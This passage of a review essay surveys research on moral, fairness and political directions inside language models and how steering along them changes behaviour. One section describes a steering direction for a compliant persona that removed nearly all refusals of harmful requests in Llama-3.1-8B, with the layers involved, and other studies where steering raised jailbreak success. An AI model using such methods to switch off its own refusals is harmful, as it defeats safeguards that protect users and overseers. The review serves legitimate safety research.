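The vector also worked in other games. In the Trust Game, where a player sends money that is tripled and hopes to get some back, the average share sent rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with the vector added and fell to 2.8% with it subtracted. Answers to three arithmetic puzzles barely changed, which is evidence against the vector simply pushing the model towards larger or smaller numbers. However, each puzzle has one right answer, and a model confident of that answer would be hard to steer away from it.

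The vector might represent fairness, generosity or just the absence of selfishness. The no-persona result was already close to the generous one, so about 90% of the contrast between the two prompts comes from selfishness. Variants of the game could help separate fairness from generosity. An equal outcome requires giving $20 if each dollar given becomes four, and $80 if each dollar shrinks to a quarter of its value. A fairness vector should move the model towards these amounts, while a generosity vector should keep raising its gifts past them.

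Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, provide a clearer example of generosity. They derived an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from answers to moral dilemmas about charity, volunteering and helping colleagues. Adding the vector raised the average gift in the Dictator Game from $15 to $55, more than an equal split. Subtracting a large multiple of it also increased gifts, so selfishness may not be the opposite end of the same direction.

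The label "altruism" can even refer to opposite behaviour. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B with accepted offers labelled "high altruism" and rejected ones "low altruism", although a purely selfish player would accept any offer above zero. Steering toward "high altruism" in this sense would make a model more willing to accept unequal splits, whereas the generous vector of Zhang and colleagues raised the smallest offer the model would accept.

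A third-party game would separate fairness from generosity better. In the task used in *Outraged AI* (2025), a participant watches someone divide 30 points and can give up some of their own points to reduce that person's earnings to zero. Punishing an unfair division this way gives nobody more points, so a vector for generosity would probably not increase such punishment, while a vector for fairness should.

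### Fairness as equal treatment

A model treats people equally if characteristics such as race and gender don't affect its decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. With simple prompts, instructions not to discriminate nearly eliminated the bias. When the prompts also included details such as a real company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates were up to 12 percentage points higher for Black candidates than for white ones, and for women than for men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

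For the open models, Karvonen and Marks computed race and gender directions from a separate synthetic dataset. They then set each activation's projection onto these directions to a neutral value, at every layer and token:

$$h' = h - (u\cdot h - b)\,u$$

Here $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections. If those averages are 2 and 6, every résumé's projection is set to 4. This method reduced the differences to below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1 point. It also reduced bias when membership of a college's alumni network was the only signal of race, although the directions came from explicit signals. Ordinary ablation left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint method lowered their scores on a general knowledge test by 1.1 and 3.7 points, and two other models lost less than half a point.

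This success does not depend on any representation of fairness, because the intervention keeps race and gender from influencing the decision. According to Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan had earlier removed a race subspace from two smaller models. This roughly halved the bias but generalised poorly to new prompt templates.

A direction for fairness as a subject would probably not do the same job. Suppose the model scores two applicants with activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ by a weighted sum $w$. Adding a fairness direction $u$ to both leaves the gap between them unchanged:

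$$w\cdot(h_1+\alpha u) - w\cdot(h_2+\alpha u) = w\cdot(h_1-h_2)$$

In a real model, later layers could respond to the added vector by giving race less weight. But steering does not guarantee this, and both applicants might get higher scores instead. The race direction is equally unsuited to the Dictator Game, where the other player is anonymous, so hiding race should not change how the model divides the money.

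## Does the layout match human moral psychology?

Most studies of moral concepts inside language models sort their texts by categories that psychologists devised for people. Psychologists disagree about whether those categories describe separate parts of moral judgement, and some researchers hope the layout inside the models can help settle this.

### Two theories of moral judgement

Moral Foundations Theory divides morality into distinct concerns and links each one to a different problem in human evolution. For example, someone can condemn burning a flag as disloyal even if it hurts nobody. In the theory, care and fairness are "individualizing" concerns, and loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" ones. Conservatives tend to give the binding concerns more weight than liberals do.

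The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray defend the Theory of Dyadic Morality, which holds that moral judgements largely reduce to perceived harm by one party to another. On this view, people who condemn flag burning see a victim, such as bereaved soldiers' families or the nation itself. The theory doesn't require flag burning to resemble assault in any other way.

The human evidence lies in between. Yu and colleagues summarise that studies often find several moral concerns, but that these are correlated. The two groups also do not appear consistently across cultures.

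### Fourteen models and Reddit posts

Yu and colleagues ran the largest test of whether moral directions in models match human labels. They studied seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The first version of their study, released in January 2026, covered only two models, both instruction-tuned, so it couldn't show whether the directions came from pretraining.

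The researchers started from the Moral Foundations Vignettes and had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write more scenarios, until each foundation had just over 200. In one care scenario, a teenager laughs at someone fumbling with their groceries. Another category covers breaches of social convention. The direction for each foundation is the difference between the model's mean last-token activation on that foundation's scenarios and its mean last-token activation on the convention breaches.

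The test material was very different. It consisted of Reddit posts that people had labelled with the foundation they express, limited to posts with a single, high-confidence label. Yu and colleagues projected each post onto the directions and compared posts about a foundation with a baseline group. Their main measure is nearly the same as Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread $s$ within a group:

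$$d = \frac{\bar s_{\text{foundation}} - \bar s_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

All 35 combinations of base model and foundation showed some separation, with $d$ above 0.15. A post about the foundation outscored a baseline post more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. Yu and colleagues conclude that predicting the next word is enough to produce a separate direction for each foundation.

### What effects of this size mean

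If the two groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the best cut-off classifies a share $\Phi(d/2)$ of posts correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Political party is a useful comparison. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to train a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations to distinguish Republican from Democratic tweets. The last two columns of the table follow from $d$ and the bell-curve assumption.

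| What the direction separates | $d$ | Best accuracy | Overlap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any foundation, at the reported floor | 0.15 | 53% | 94% |
| Loyalty, median base model | 0.25 | 55% | 90% |
| Authority, median base model | 0.39 | 58% | 85% |
| Average foundation in Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest base model | 0.59 | 62% | 77% |
| Republican and Democratic tweets | 1.94 | 83% | 33% |

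Effects like those for the foundations support claims about averages over many posts. With 1,000 posts in each group, even a $d$ of 0.15 is more than three standard errors from zero. But with effects this small, using a direction to decide which foundation a particular post expresses would be little better than guessing.

The comparison somewhat favors party, because Tam trained and tested on tweets, while the moral directions had to carry over from one-sentence scenarios to Reddit. Tam also used a trained probe, which ranked a Republican tweet above a Democratic one 94.5% of the time, while a simple difference in means did so only 71.5% of the time. The equivalent of that 71.5% for the average foundation in Qwen2.5-7B is 66%, so the moral directions might do much better with a trained probe.

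The choice of layer, by contrast, can inflate the separation. For each foundation, Yu and colleagues report the layer with the largest separation, considering only layers where the foundation's posts score higher than the baseline. Noël's test with shuffled labels showed that even a meaningless direction can score well under this kind of selection. Yu and colleagues include no random directions for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 0.15 floor is due to chance.

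### Which foundations the models keep apart

A model with a single direction for moral content could pass all 35 tests, because each test compares one foundation with the baseline, not with another foundation. Yu and colleagues report comparisons between foundations in an appendix, and these are more informative about pluralism.

Loyalty and authority were barely distinguishable in all 14 models, with separations from 0.06 to 0.27. Sanctity was clearly separate in 12 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, its separation from authority was 0.82, compared with 0.07 for loyalty. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory pairs it with care. The concepts roughly form three clusters: care, sanctity, and a combination of fairness, loyalty and authority.

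This pattern doesn't match the individualizing and binding groups, which Reblitz-Richardson also failed to find in a smaller set of models. It also conflicts with the claim that models have five irreducible moral dimensions. Yu and colleagues suggest that fairness, loyalty and authority lie close together because pretraining and post-training both reward compliance. Post-training can't be the main reason loyalty and authority are close, since they are also close in all seven base models. They may be close just because posts about loyalty and posts about authority discuss similar subjects, such as governments and nations.

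### What post-training changes

Post-training had different effects in different model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the foundation's posts scored below the baseline in 33% of layers before post-training and 4% after. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, this share fell from 25% to 3%. A meaningless direction would score them below the baseline in about half the layers, so the base models' directions were quite unreliable on Reddit posts, and post-training made them much more consistent.

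In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, the separation shrank for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34. Part of this drop could come from the method, which compares the base and post-trained models at the layer where the base model did best. That makes a fall more likely even if post-training changes nothing overall. Because this bias works against increases, it makes those that do appear more convincing, such as the rise of 0.35 for care in Llama-3.1-8B.

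Li and colleagues, by contrast, compared 23 models and found that base and post-trained versions of the same model mostly organised moral categories in similar ways across the layers. The two results are compatible, because a direction can become more consistent across layers while the relations between categories stay roughly the same.

### What the sparse features respond to

Yu and colleagues found the sparse autoencoder features closest to each foundation's direction, then had GPT-5.1 describe the web texts that most activated those features. Five experts in the theory checked the descriptions.

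Some features divide a foundation sensibly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, has separate care features for physical suffering and emotional distress. Other features look more like topics than moral concerns. One of Qwen2.5-7B's care features responds to descriptions of healthy, low-calorie food, one of Llama's fairness features responds to discussions of the quality of scientific studies, and several of Qwen3-30B's authority features respond to the founding of institutions. Yu and colleagues found no loyalty features with a confident label, which they attribute to their limited sample of 50,000 documents.

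A model may well connect food with care through health, but a feature that is active on diet advice is not by itself evidence that the model is making a moral judgement.

### Steering a moral questionnaire

To test whether the directions affect answers, Yu and colleagues steered all 14 models along them during the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which is answered with ratings from 1 to 5. The steering strength ranged from −20% to +20% of the activation's usual length. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose roughly linearly with steering strength.

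The straight lines are unsurprising because, as in Liga and Yu's pilot, small pushes have roughly linear effects whatever the direction represents. Yu and colleagues searched every layer for those where the score rose linearly, then used the one with the steepest rise. Random directions would probably pass this search fairly often, but again, Yu and colleagues didn't test any.

The effect varied widely between models. Going by the reported slopes, the strongest steering raised scores by about 0.28 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.52 in the instruction-tuned Mistral, but by less than 0.1 in their base versions. In the Qwen models, the base versions were two to four times as responsive as the tuned ones. Steering with ten sparse features per foundation had a larger effect than steering with the original direction in 17 of 20 cases. Steering reduced general knowledge scores only slightly,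 by at most 2.25 percentage points with the original directions and 3.45 with the sparse features.

Yu and colleagues report how steering towards care changes the care score, but not the other four scores. Without those, it is unclear whether the steering affects care specifically or raises ratings in general, much as Lu and colleagues' judgement axis moves models towards agreement.

A further, more specific test steers models along the difference between care and authority, then measures their answers to a separate questionnaire about Schwartz's values. Pushing towards care should raise values such as benevolence and lower values such as conformity. The change had the predicted sign in 76% of 84 cases (six measures in each of 14 models). These cases are far from independent, because some of the measures are averages of others and most of the models come in related pairs. Still, all six changes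 had the predicted sign in eight of the models, which is decent evidence that the direction has some of the meaning its name suggests.

The results for political ideology are much weaker than the main text of the study implies. Steering towards care should make a model describe itself as more liberal, but it did so in only four of 14 models. It had essentially no effect in four others and made the remaining six describe themselves as slightly more conservative. Yu and colleagues suspect that post-training discourages models from stating political views, which could explain why some models showed no effect. It can't explain the results for the base models, which have had no post-training. Three of them moved in the predicted direction and four in the opposite one.

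### Human ratings and brain data

Another approach compares the layout directly with people's moral judgments. *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* (Karami, Zandi and Hatami, 2025) reports that moral foundations are easiest to read from the middle layers of several mid-sized models. Activations in these layers also predicted how wrong people judged acts to be.

For the brain, they used representational similarity analysis. This method computes how similar each pair of scenarios is inside the model, $A_{ij}$, and how similar the brain's responses to the same pair are, $B_{ij}$, then correlates the two lists:

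$$\text{RSA} = \text{corr}_{\,i<j}\,(A_{ij},\,B_{ij})$$

The middle layers matched the posterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, more closely than they matched any other region. The comparison is possible because the method doesn't require pairing a model's dimensions with a brain's, but the method can't show why two scenarios are similar. If both the model and the brain distinguish violent scenarios from non-violent ones, the correlation will be positive whether or not either is judging them morally.

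A match with this region is hard to interpret because the region isn't specific to morality. *Contextual and Perceptual Brain Processes Underlying Moral Cognition*, an analysis of many imaging studies, finds that moral tasks reliably engage it. But it belongs to the default network, which is also involved in imagining events and thinking about other people's minds. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review, concludes more broadly that no brain system is specific to moral values as opposed to other values. A match could therefore mean that the model and the brain both track who did what to whom in a story.

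PsyPost's *New neuroscience research provides fascinating insights into the mystery of moral cognition* (2023) describes a study that compared moral violations with breaches of convention, such as eating cereal with water. Moral violations engaged a distributed brain network that included the posterior cingulate. Yu and colleagues use the same contrast for their directions, so the same scenarios could be used to compare the brain data directly with those directions.

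Karami and colleagues also found a hierarchy consistent with Moral Foundations Theory, and perpendicular dimensions for the individual foundations and their broader groups. The right angles aren't informative, because the method, partial least squares correlation, always produces perpendicular dimensions. The hierarchy conflicts with what Yu and colleagues found in 14 models, so it may depend on the scenarios or on how the analysis used the scenarios' labels.

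The match is weaker for everyday judgements. Li and colleagues compared how similarly four models represent different actions with how similarly people judge those actions morally. The correlation, averaged over layers, was only 0.05 to 0.06. Noise in the labels must lower this figure, but there is still a lot of room for improvement.

They then trained the models in two ways on the same human judgements. Training the models to prefer the human verdict raised their accuracy on new actions to between 69% and 78%, but hardly changed the correlation. Training the activations to match the human similarities raised the correlation to between 0.24 and 0.28, but improved the verdicts only slightly. So a model can learn to judge more like people without arranging moral concepts more like people do, and it can learn a more human arrangement with only slightly better verdicts.

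### Political perspective

Liberals and conservatives differ in which moral concerns they emphasise, so political views are a natural place to look for moral structure. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three 7-billion-parameter chat models to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians. They trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads to predict each politician's liberal-conservative position, as measured by voting records.

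Predictions from the best attention heads had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the actual positions of politicians left out of the probes' training. With shuffled labels, the correlation was about 0.15. Non-linear probes did no better than linear ones overall.

This doesn't show that the models can place politicians along a continuous scale. Suppose two parties are equally large and every member of one votes to the left of every member of the other. A score that records only a politician's party then has a rank correlation of $\sqrt{3}/2$, or 0.87, with the full ranking. Correlations within each party would show whether the probes detect more than party membership.

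Other results suggest that the probes detect more than politicians' names. Without retraining, they predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.80. Adding the probes' directions while the models wrote essays on issues such as immigration and abortion also shifted the essays' slant, which correlated with steering strength at 0.38 to 0.61.

Kim and colleagues warn that a single axis may suit the polarised United States better than other countries. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues argue that a single axis conflates distinct political concepts, and they use several dimensions instead.

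A political direction can also capture style. When Tam steered Llama along the party direction, the model sometimes attributed invented quotations to real politicians from the matching side. The direction evidently encodes whom each side likes to quote as well as its beliefs.

The moral layout changes with the perspective a model adopts. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican, and recomputed the directions for 33 contrasts each time. Without a persona, a word's position from liberal to conservative was unrelated to its position from good to bad (correlation 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (correlation 0.75). Under the conservative persona, the relation reversed, and words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (correlation 0.79).

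Kozlowski and colleagues also trained morality probes on everyday actions, without any persona, and applied them unchanged to controversial ones. For actions that conservatives tend to endorse, the probes' median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21% under the liberal persona and 67 to 97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe. The probes remained accurate on uncontroversial actions under both personas. A model's layout therefore seems to change with the persona for acts that divide people, while staying fairly stable for acts that nearly everyone judges alike.

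### Whether separate directions support pluralism

Separable directions are compatible with the harm-based theory, although Yu and colleagues argue that they favor Moral Foundations Theory. According to the harm-based theory, people condemn betrayal, cheating and desecration because they perceive harm in all of them. This doesn't imply that descriptions of the three are indistinguishable. A model could easily distinguish a text about treason from one about incest and still classify both as wrong because of harm.

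The categories also come from the theory under test. The scenarios, the labels on the Reddit posts and the steering questionnaire all use its five foundations. Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) recognised this problem in their brain study of harm and purity violations. Because they had sorted the violations in advance, they could not directly assess how the brain would organise an unsorted set. Reblitz-Richardson clustered moral sentences without using labels, and the clusters bore almost no relation to the foundations.

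A more basic difficulty is that models learn from what people write. People write about morality to persuade, to justify themselves or to signal which side they are on, and the reasons they give may have had little to do with their judgement. If people condemn flag burning because they picture grieving families but write about loyalty and honour, a model will learn to associate flag burning with loyalty and honour.

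The persona experiment partly supports this worry. Kozlowski and colleagues trained simple word vectors, which reflect only which words appear near each other, on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. Across eight models, the differences between the liberal and conservative vectors had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between the models' liberal and conservative personas. Much of what changes when a model adopts a political perspective is therefore already present in partisan word use, which simple word vectors can capture without making judgements.

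Yu and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the relations they found between foundations do not directly test the theory as an account of human moral thinking. This is a better reading of their evidence than the main text's claim that it supports pluralism. Their results do support the claim that people write about care and sanctity in recognisably different ways, and that models learn these differences.

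A more relevant test would ask what a model's condemnation depends on. Let $W$ be how wrong the model rates an act, $H$ how much harm it perceives, and $b_k$ an extra amount for foundation $k$:

$$W = aH + b_k$$

The harm-based theory predicts that every $b_k$ is close to zero once $H$ includes harm to groups and institutions. Pluralism predicts that acts such as burning a flag in private are still judged wrong even when $H$ is low. Researchers could then remove the model's information about harm and check whether its outputs still rate disloyalty and desecration as wrong.

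If it did, that would show that a model can learn to condemn such acts without relying on harm, but not that the people who wrote the training text perceived no victim, which is what the two theories disagree about.

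## What happens when a model is steered along a moral direction

If moral directions overlap, steering a model along one of them also moves it along the others. The angles between the directions give a first estimate of these side effects. In layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson's care and fairness directions have a cosine of 0.26. Adding $\alpha$ units of the care direction $u_c$ to an activation $h$ changes the reading on the fairness direction $u_f$ by

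$$u_f\cdot(h+\alpha u_c) - u_f\cdot h = \alpha\,(u_f\cdot u_c) = 0.26\,\alpha$$

Steering a model's activations one unit along the care direction also moves them 0.26 units along fairness, 0.25 along loyalty and 0.19 along authority, because those are the cosines of the three directions with care.

Whether a shift of 0.26 is large depends on how much the fairness reading normally varies across ordinary texts. The shift would be 2.6 standard deviations if the standard deviation were 0.1, but only 0.13 standard deviations if it were 2.

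### Removing the overlap

One can remove the overlap before steering by subtracting the part of the care direction that lies along fairness:

$$v = u_c - (u_f\cdot u_c)\,u_f$$

Now $u_f\cdot v = 0$, so adding $v$ doesn't change the fairness reading. Little seems to be lost, since $v$ keeps $\sqrt{1-0.26^2}$, or 97%, of the original length.

If every pair of the six foundation vectors has a cosine of 0.26, removing one vector's overlap with the other five leaves 91% of its length but lowers its cosine with the part that all six share from 0.51 to 0.20. If that shared part is responsible for much of the change in a model's behaviour, steering with the cleaned vector will be more selective but weaker.

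Steering can also change a model's behaviour without changing a probe's reading. Suppose a probe measures fairness along (1, 0), but the model's fair or unfair choices depend on (0.6, 0.8). Adding one unit of a cleaned care vector, (0, 1), doesn't change the reading, but it moves the model's activations by 0.8 along the direction that affects its choices. Wollschläger and colleagues found that later layers can also mix directions that start at right angles.

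*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that steering vectors built for other purposes change how often jailbreaks succeed. Removing the refusal component from these vectors reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. The vectors also made models refuse harmless requests more often.

### A persona that turns off refusal

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a direction for a compliant persona by contrasting instructions to be compliant with opposite ones. When they added this direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's refusals of 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. The steered model complied with 42% of the requests and produced incoherent or only partly harmful text for 56%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusals fell from 69% to 32%. The persona direction's cosine with the refusal direction was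 −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, which would suggest a more modest effect on refusals.

Zhong and Li argue that the model still computes a refusal, and that the persona blocks its expression in later layers. They added the persona direction at layer 20, so the most informative tests are those that removed it at later layers. Removing it at layer 22 restored Llama's refusals to 86%, and removing it at layer 24 restored them to 50%, while removing a random direction at layer 22 left them at 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, but this mostly undoes the steering. Removing it at layer 18 had no effect because it had not yet been added.

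Some of the drop may still come from direct overlap. The steering strength was three times a reference length, so with a cosine of −0.18, steering moved activations away from refusal by about half that length. Repeating the experiment with the refusal component removed from the persona vector would show how much of the drop comes from this overlap. Either way, a developer would have been badly wrong to judge the vector safe from its small cosine.

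### Moral vectors in English and Chinese

In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a separate vector for each of five moral foundations. They first checked whether moral directions carry over between languages, since a probe that relied on particular English words should fail on Chinese. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 4,208 English and 11,014 Chinese sentences around words from moral dictionaries. Each virtuous sentence is paired with a contrasting one that has the same opening and a similar structure. For example, one pair contrasts showing compassion with showing apathy at an animal shelter.

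A linear probe sorted the sentences into ten classes, a virtue and a vice for each foundation. At the best layers it was about 66% accurate in English and 63% in Chinese, where chance is 10%. Transfer between the languages was uneven. For care, probes trained on Chinese did 28 percentage points better on English than probes trained on English did on Chinese. For the virtue side of sanctity, the gap was 30 points in the other direction. For cheating, loyalty and disobedience, transfer was poor in both directions.

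Hu and colleagues attribute the asymmetries to culture, suggesting for example that the Confucian idea of benevolence is broader than English "care". The dictionaries are a simpler explanation for some of the asymmetries, since the Chinese one lists incorruptibility under loyalty, while an English speaker would probably class it as fairness. A probe's cut-off may also fail to transfer even when its direction does. The successful transfers are evidence that the probes don't just rely on memorised words. But a multilingual model may represent "compassion" and its Chinese translation similarly, so a probe could still be responding to the meaning of single words.

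To steer the model, Hu and colleagues computed difference-in-means vectors between the virtue and vice sentences at layer 17. They had the model continue neutral openings, such as one in which an elderly woman drops her groceries, and GPT-5 classified the continuations as virtuous, vicious or neutral. The table gives the share classified as virtuous.

| Foundation | Steered towards vice | No steering | Steered towards virtue |
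|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20% | 65% | 92% |
| Sanctity | 17% | 65% | 90% |
| Authority | 17% | 55% | 87% |
| Fairness | 14% | 36% | 76% |
| Loyalty | 17% | 58% | 61% |

The study's main text reports that more than 85% of continuations were virtuous across the foundations, but the rates for fairness and loyalty were not that high. Halving the steering strength raised loyalty's rate to 69%, so stronger steering isn't always more effective.

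Spillover also occurs inside the model. The fairness and loyalty vectors also raised the probe's score for respect for authority, and every vector lowered the score for degradation. The continuations suggest that tone may be part of what the vectors share. When steered towards vice, the model described a historic temple as stinking and a pupil as storming out of class in anger. The virtue sentences are also mostly pleasant, and the vice sentences are mostly unpleasant.

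### Combining the vectors to improve safety

A single vector did little for safety, and neither did the average of all five. Hu and colleagues therefore made the mixture depend on the request. If $P_f$ is the probe's probability that the text expresses the vice of foundation $f$, and $V_f$ is that foundation's vector, the model receives

$$V = \sum_f \lambda\,\max(0,\;P_f-\tau)\,V_f$$

With the threshold $\tau$ at 0.2, a request that scores 0.5 for cruelty and 0.3 for betrayal gets 0.3λ of the care vector and 0.1λ of the loyalty vector. A request that scores below 0.2 on everything gets no steering.

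Steering reduced successful attacks on HarmBench to 19.66% and needless refusals on XSTest to 2.00%. In one case the steered model declined to advertise a toxic mixture of cleaning products, and in another it helped someone find a vet to put down a sick dog, a request the original model had refused. Hu and colleagues tried several thresholds on these same two benchmarks, and 0.2 gave the lowest error on both, so results on new requests would probably be somewhat worse.

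It is unclear why a push towards virtue would cause refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that making a request look more harmful to a model makes it refuse, so one might expect a push away from vice to reduce refusals. The vector may mainly affect the character of the reply rather than how the model interprets the request. Testing random vectors switched on by the same probe would show how much of the benefit depends on the vector's moral content.

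### A Norwegian questionnaire

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, compared steering with simply telling a model whom to impersonate. They gave six open models a 30-item moral questionnaire and compared the scores with those of 1,282 Norwegians. Each foundation's score runs from 6 to 36. To summarise how far a model's five scores $x$ are from the human averages $\mu$, they used

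$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how people's scores vary and correlate. A difference costs less if Norwegians themselves often differ in that way.

Only three models passed an attention check based on two control questions, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, failed it when the answer scale was reversed. Some of the models that failed the check scored close to the human averages because they gave nearly the same middle-of-the-scale answer to every question.

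A short persona describing an ordinary Norwegian respondent reduced $d^2$ from 3.65 to 2.05 in Gemma 4 E4B, from 6.26 to 2.37 in Qwen3-14B and from 11.59 to 2.69 in Qwen3-8B. Andersen and Dichas stress that the persona contains no information about the human scores, but it does describe the respondent's moral outlook as moderate. The unsteered Gemma's scores for care and fairness were close to the maximum, so an instruction to be moderate could have closed much of the gap by itself.

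For activation steering, they built each vector from a single pair of contrasting sentences and added five times that vector at layer 15. Here are Gemma's scores with the vector for loyalty versus betrayal:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
| Towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
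| Towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

Steering towards loyalty raised the authority score more than the loyalty score, and steering away from loyalty raised the loyalty score slightly instead of lowering it. In the two Qwen models, the same vector made all five scores nearly identical.

The comparison puts activation steering at a disadvantage. Andersen and Dichas chose the steering strength using a model that later failed the attention check, tried only one layer, and used one pair of sentences where other studies use dozens or hundreds. Their result shows that this simple version of steering fails, and they don't claim more than that.

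The table also shows that a model can move closer to a country's average without adopting that country's values. Steering Gemma towards betrayal cut its distance from the Norwegian average by 65%, more than the 44% that the Norwegian persona achieved. (The persona's figure averages both scale orders, so the two aren't strictly comparable.) The betrayal vector presumably just made some of Gemma's extreme answers more moderate.

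### Editing the branch between two ethical theories

In *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, Tlaie (2024) steered one model towards different schools of ethics. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) tried to gain finer control over the balance between deontology and utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences.

The researchers looked for layers where the same attention heads help predict the answers to both the utilitarian and the deontological questions in ETHICS, but pass information to different feedforward units for each theory. They called these layers branch points. To favour utilitarianism, they blocked the signal from the shared heads to the units specific to deontology. To favour deontology, they blocked the signal to the units specific to utilitarianism. They tested this on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, measuring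 the probability that the model calls its perspective utilitarian, divided by the combined probability that it names either theory.

| Model | Original | Edited towards utilitarianism | Edited towards deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 58% | 89% | 16% |

The edit meant to make Vicuna more utilitarian made it less utilitarian, though Yuan and colleagues describe this as a milder response.

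For intermediate settings, they compute a utilitarian direction $u$ and a deontological direction $d$ at each branch point. With $a = d-u$ and target shares $p_U$ and $p_D$, the smallest change that gives the desired balance is

$$\Delta h = \frac{\log(p_D/p_U) - a\cdot h}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\;a$$

If $a\cdot h = 0.5$ and $\lVert a\rVert^2 = 2$, and the target is an even split, the change is $-0.25a$, which brings $a\cdot h$ to zero. Like Karvonen and Marks's correction for race and gender, this moves each activation to a chosen value along the direction instead of adding the same amount to every activation.

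With the edits, Llama's probabilities missed their targets by an average of 2.2 percentage points across eleven settings from 0 to 100%. When the prompt stated the desired weights instead, the average miss was 15.1 points. Prompting failed only on mixtures. When asked for pure utilitarianism or pure deontology, Llama named the requested theory essentially every time, more reliably than with the edits in the table. The edits mostly preserved general abilities, except in Vicuna and Yi at settings close to pure deontology.

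The method controls which theory the model names. Yuan and colleagues picked out the feedforward units by how closely they align with the words "utilitarianism" and "deontology", so blocking them could suppress the word directly. Human raters found that the justification matched the named theory in 81% of Llama's answers and 85% of Vicuna's. This is some evidence that the answers are coherent, but the model writes the justification after the name and may only be continuing the sentence. The study doesn't measure whether the recommended action changes. Having a 60% chance of naming utilitarianism is also different from giving consequences 60% of the weight, and the study counted answers that discussed both theories as failures to follow the instructions.

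### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and control traits such as "evil", sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). They instructed a model to show or suppress a trait, then computed a difference-in-means vector from its replies. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) defines the evil trait as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that these vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces, including emergent misalignment. Like the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, an evil vector may represent a type of character more than a judgement about acts.

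Subtracting a persona vector while the model runs suppresses the trait, but Yuan and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues found that this damaged general abilities. Developers can instead prevent the trait from forming by adding the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Suppose the training data reward a shift of 3 units towards sycophancy. If the vector supplies all 3 units, fine-tuning does not push the weights in that direction, and removing the vector returns the model to about where it started. If the vector supplies only 2, the model learns the remaining 1.

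The case for preventative steering rested on evidence that it preserves general knowledge scores. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked what else it changes. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourage hallucination, with and without the vector. In the table, a hallucination score of 100% means the trait is fully present.

| Model | Hallucination score with prevention | Harmful requests answered without prevention | Harmful requests answered with prevention |
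|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 91% | 6% |

Prevention affected refusal far more than hallucination, the trait it was supposed to prevent. This side effect was not visible in knowledge scores, which moved by about two points at most. The increase in refusal is welcome, and much of it may only undo harm done by the training data, since fine-tuning on hallucinations had weakened refusal. Prevention suppressed sycophancy more than it suppressed hallucination, but safety tests gave conflicting results on the side effects. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe requests stayed at 48% on one test and rose from 42% to 59% on another. Each result comes from a single training run, and Tang and colleagues did not test the evil vector.

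### Unreliable effects

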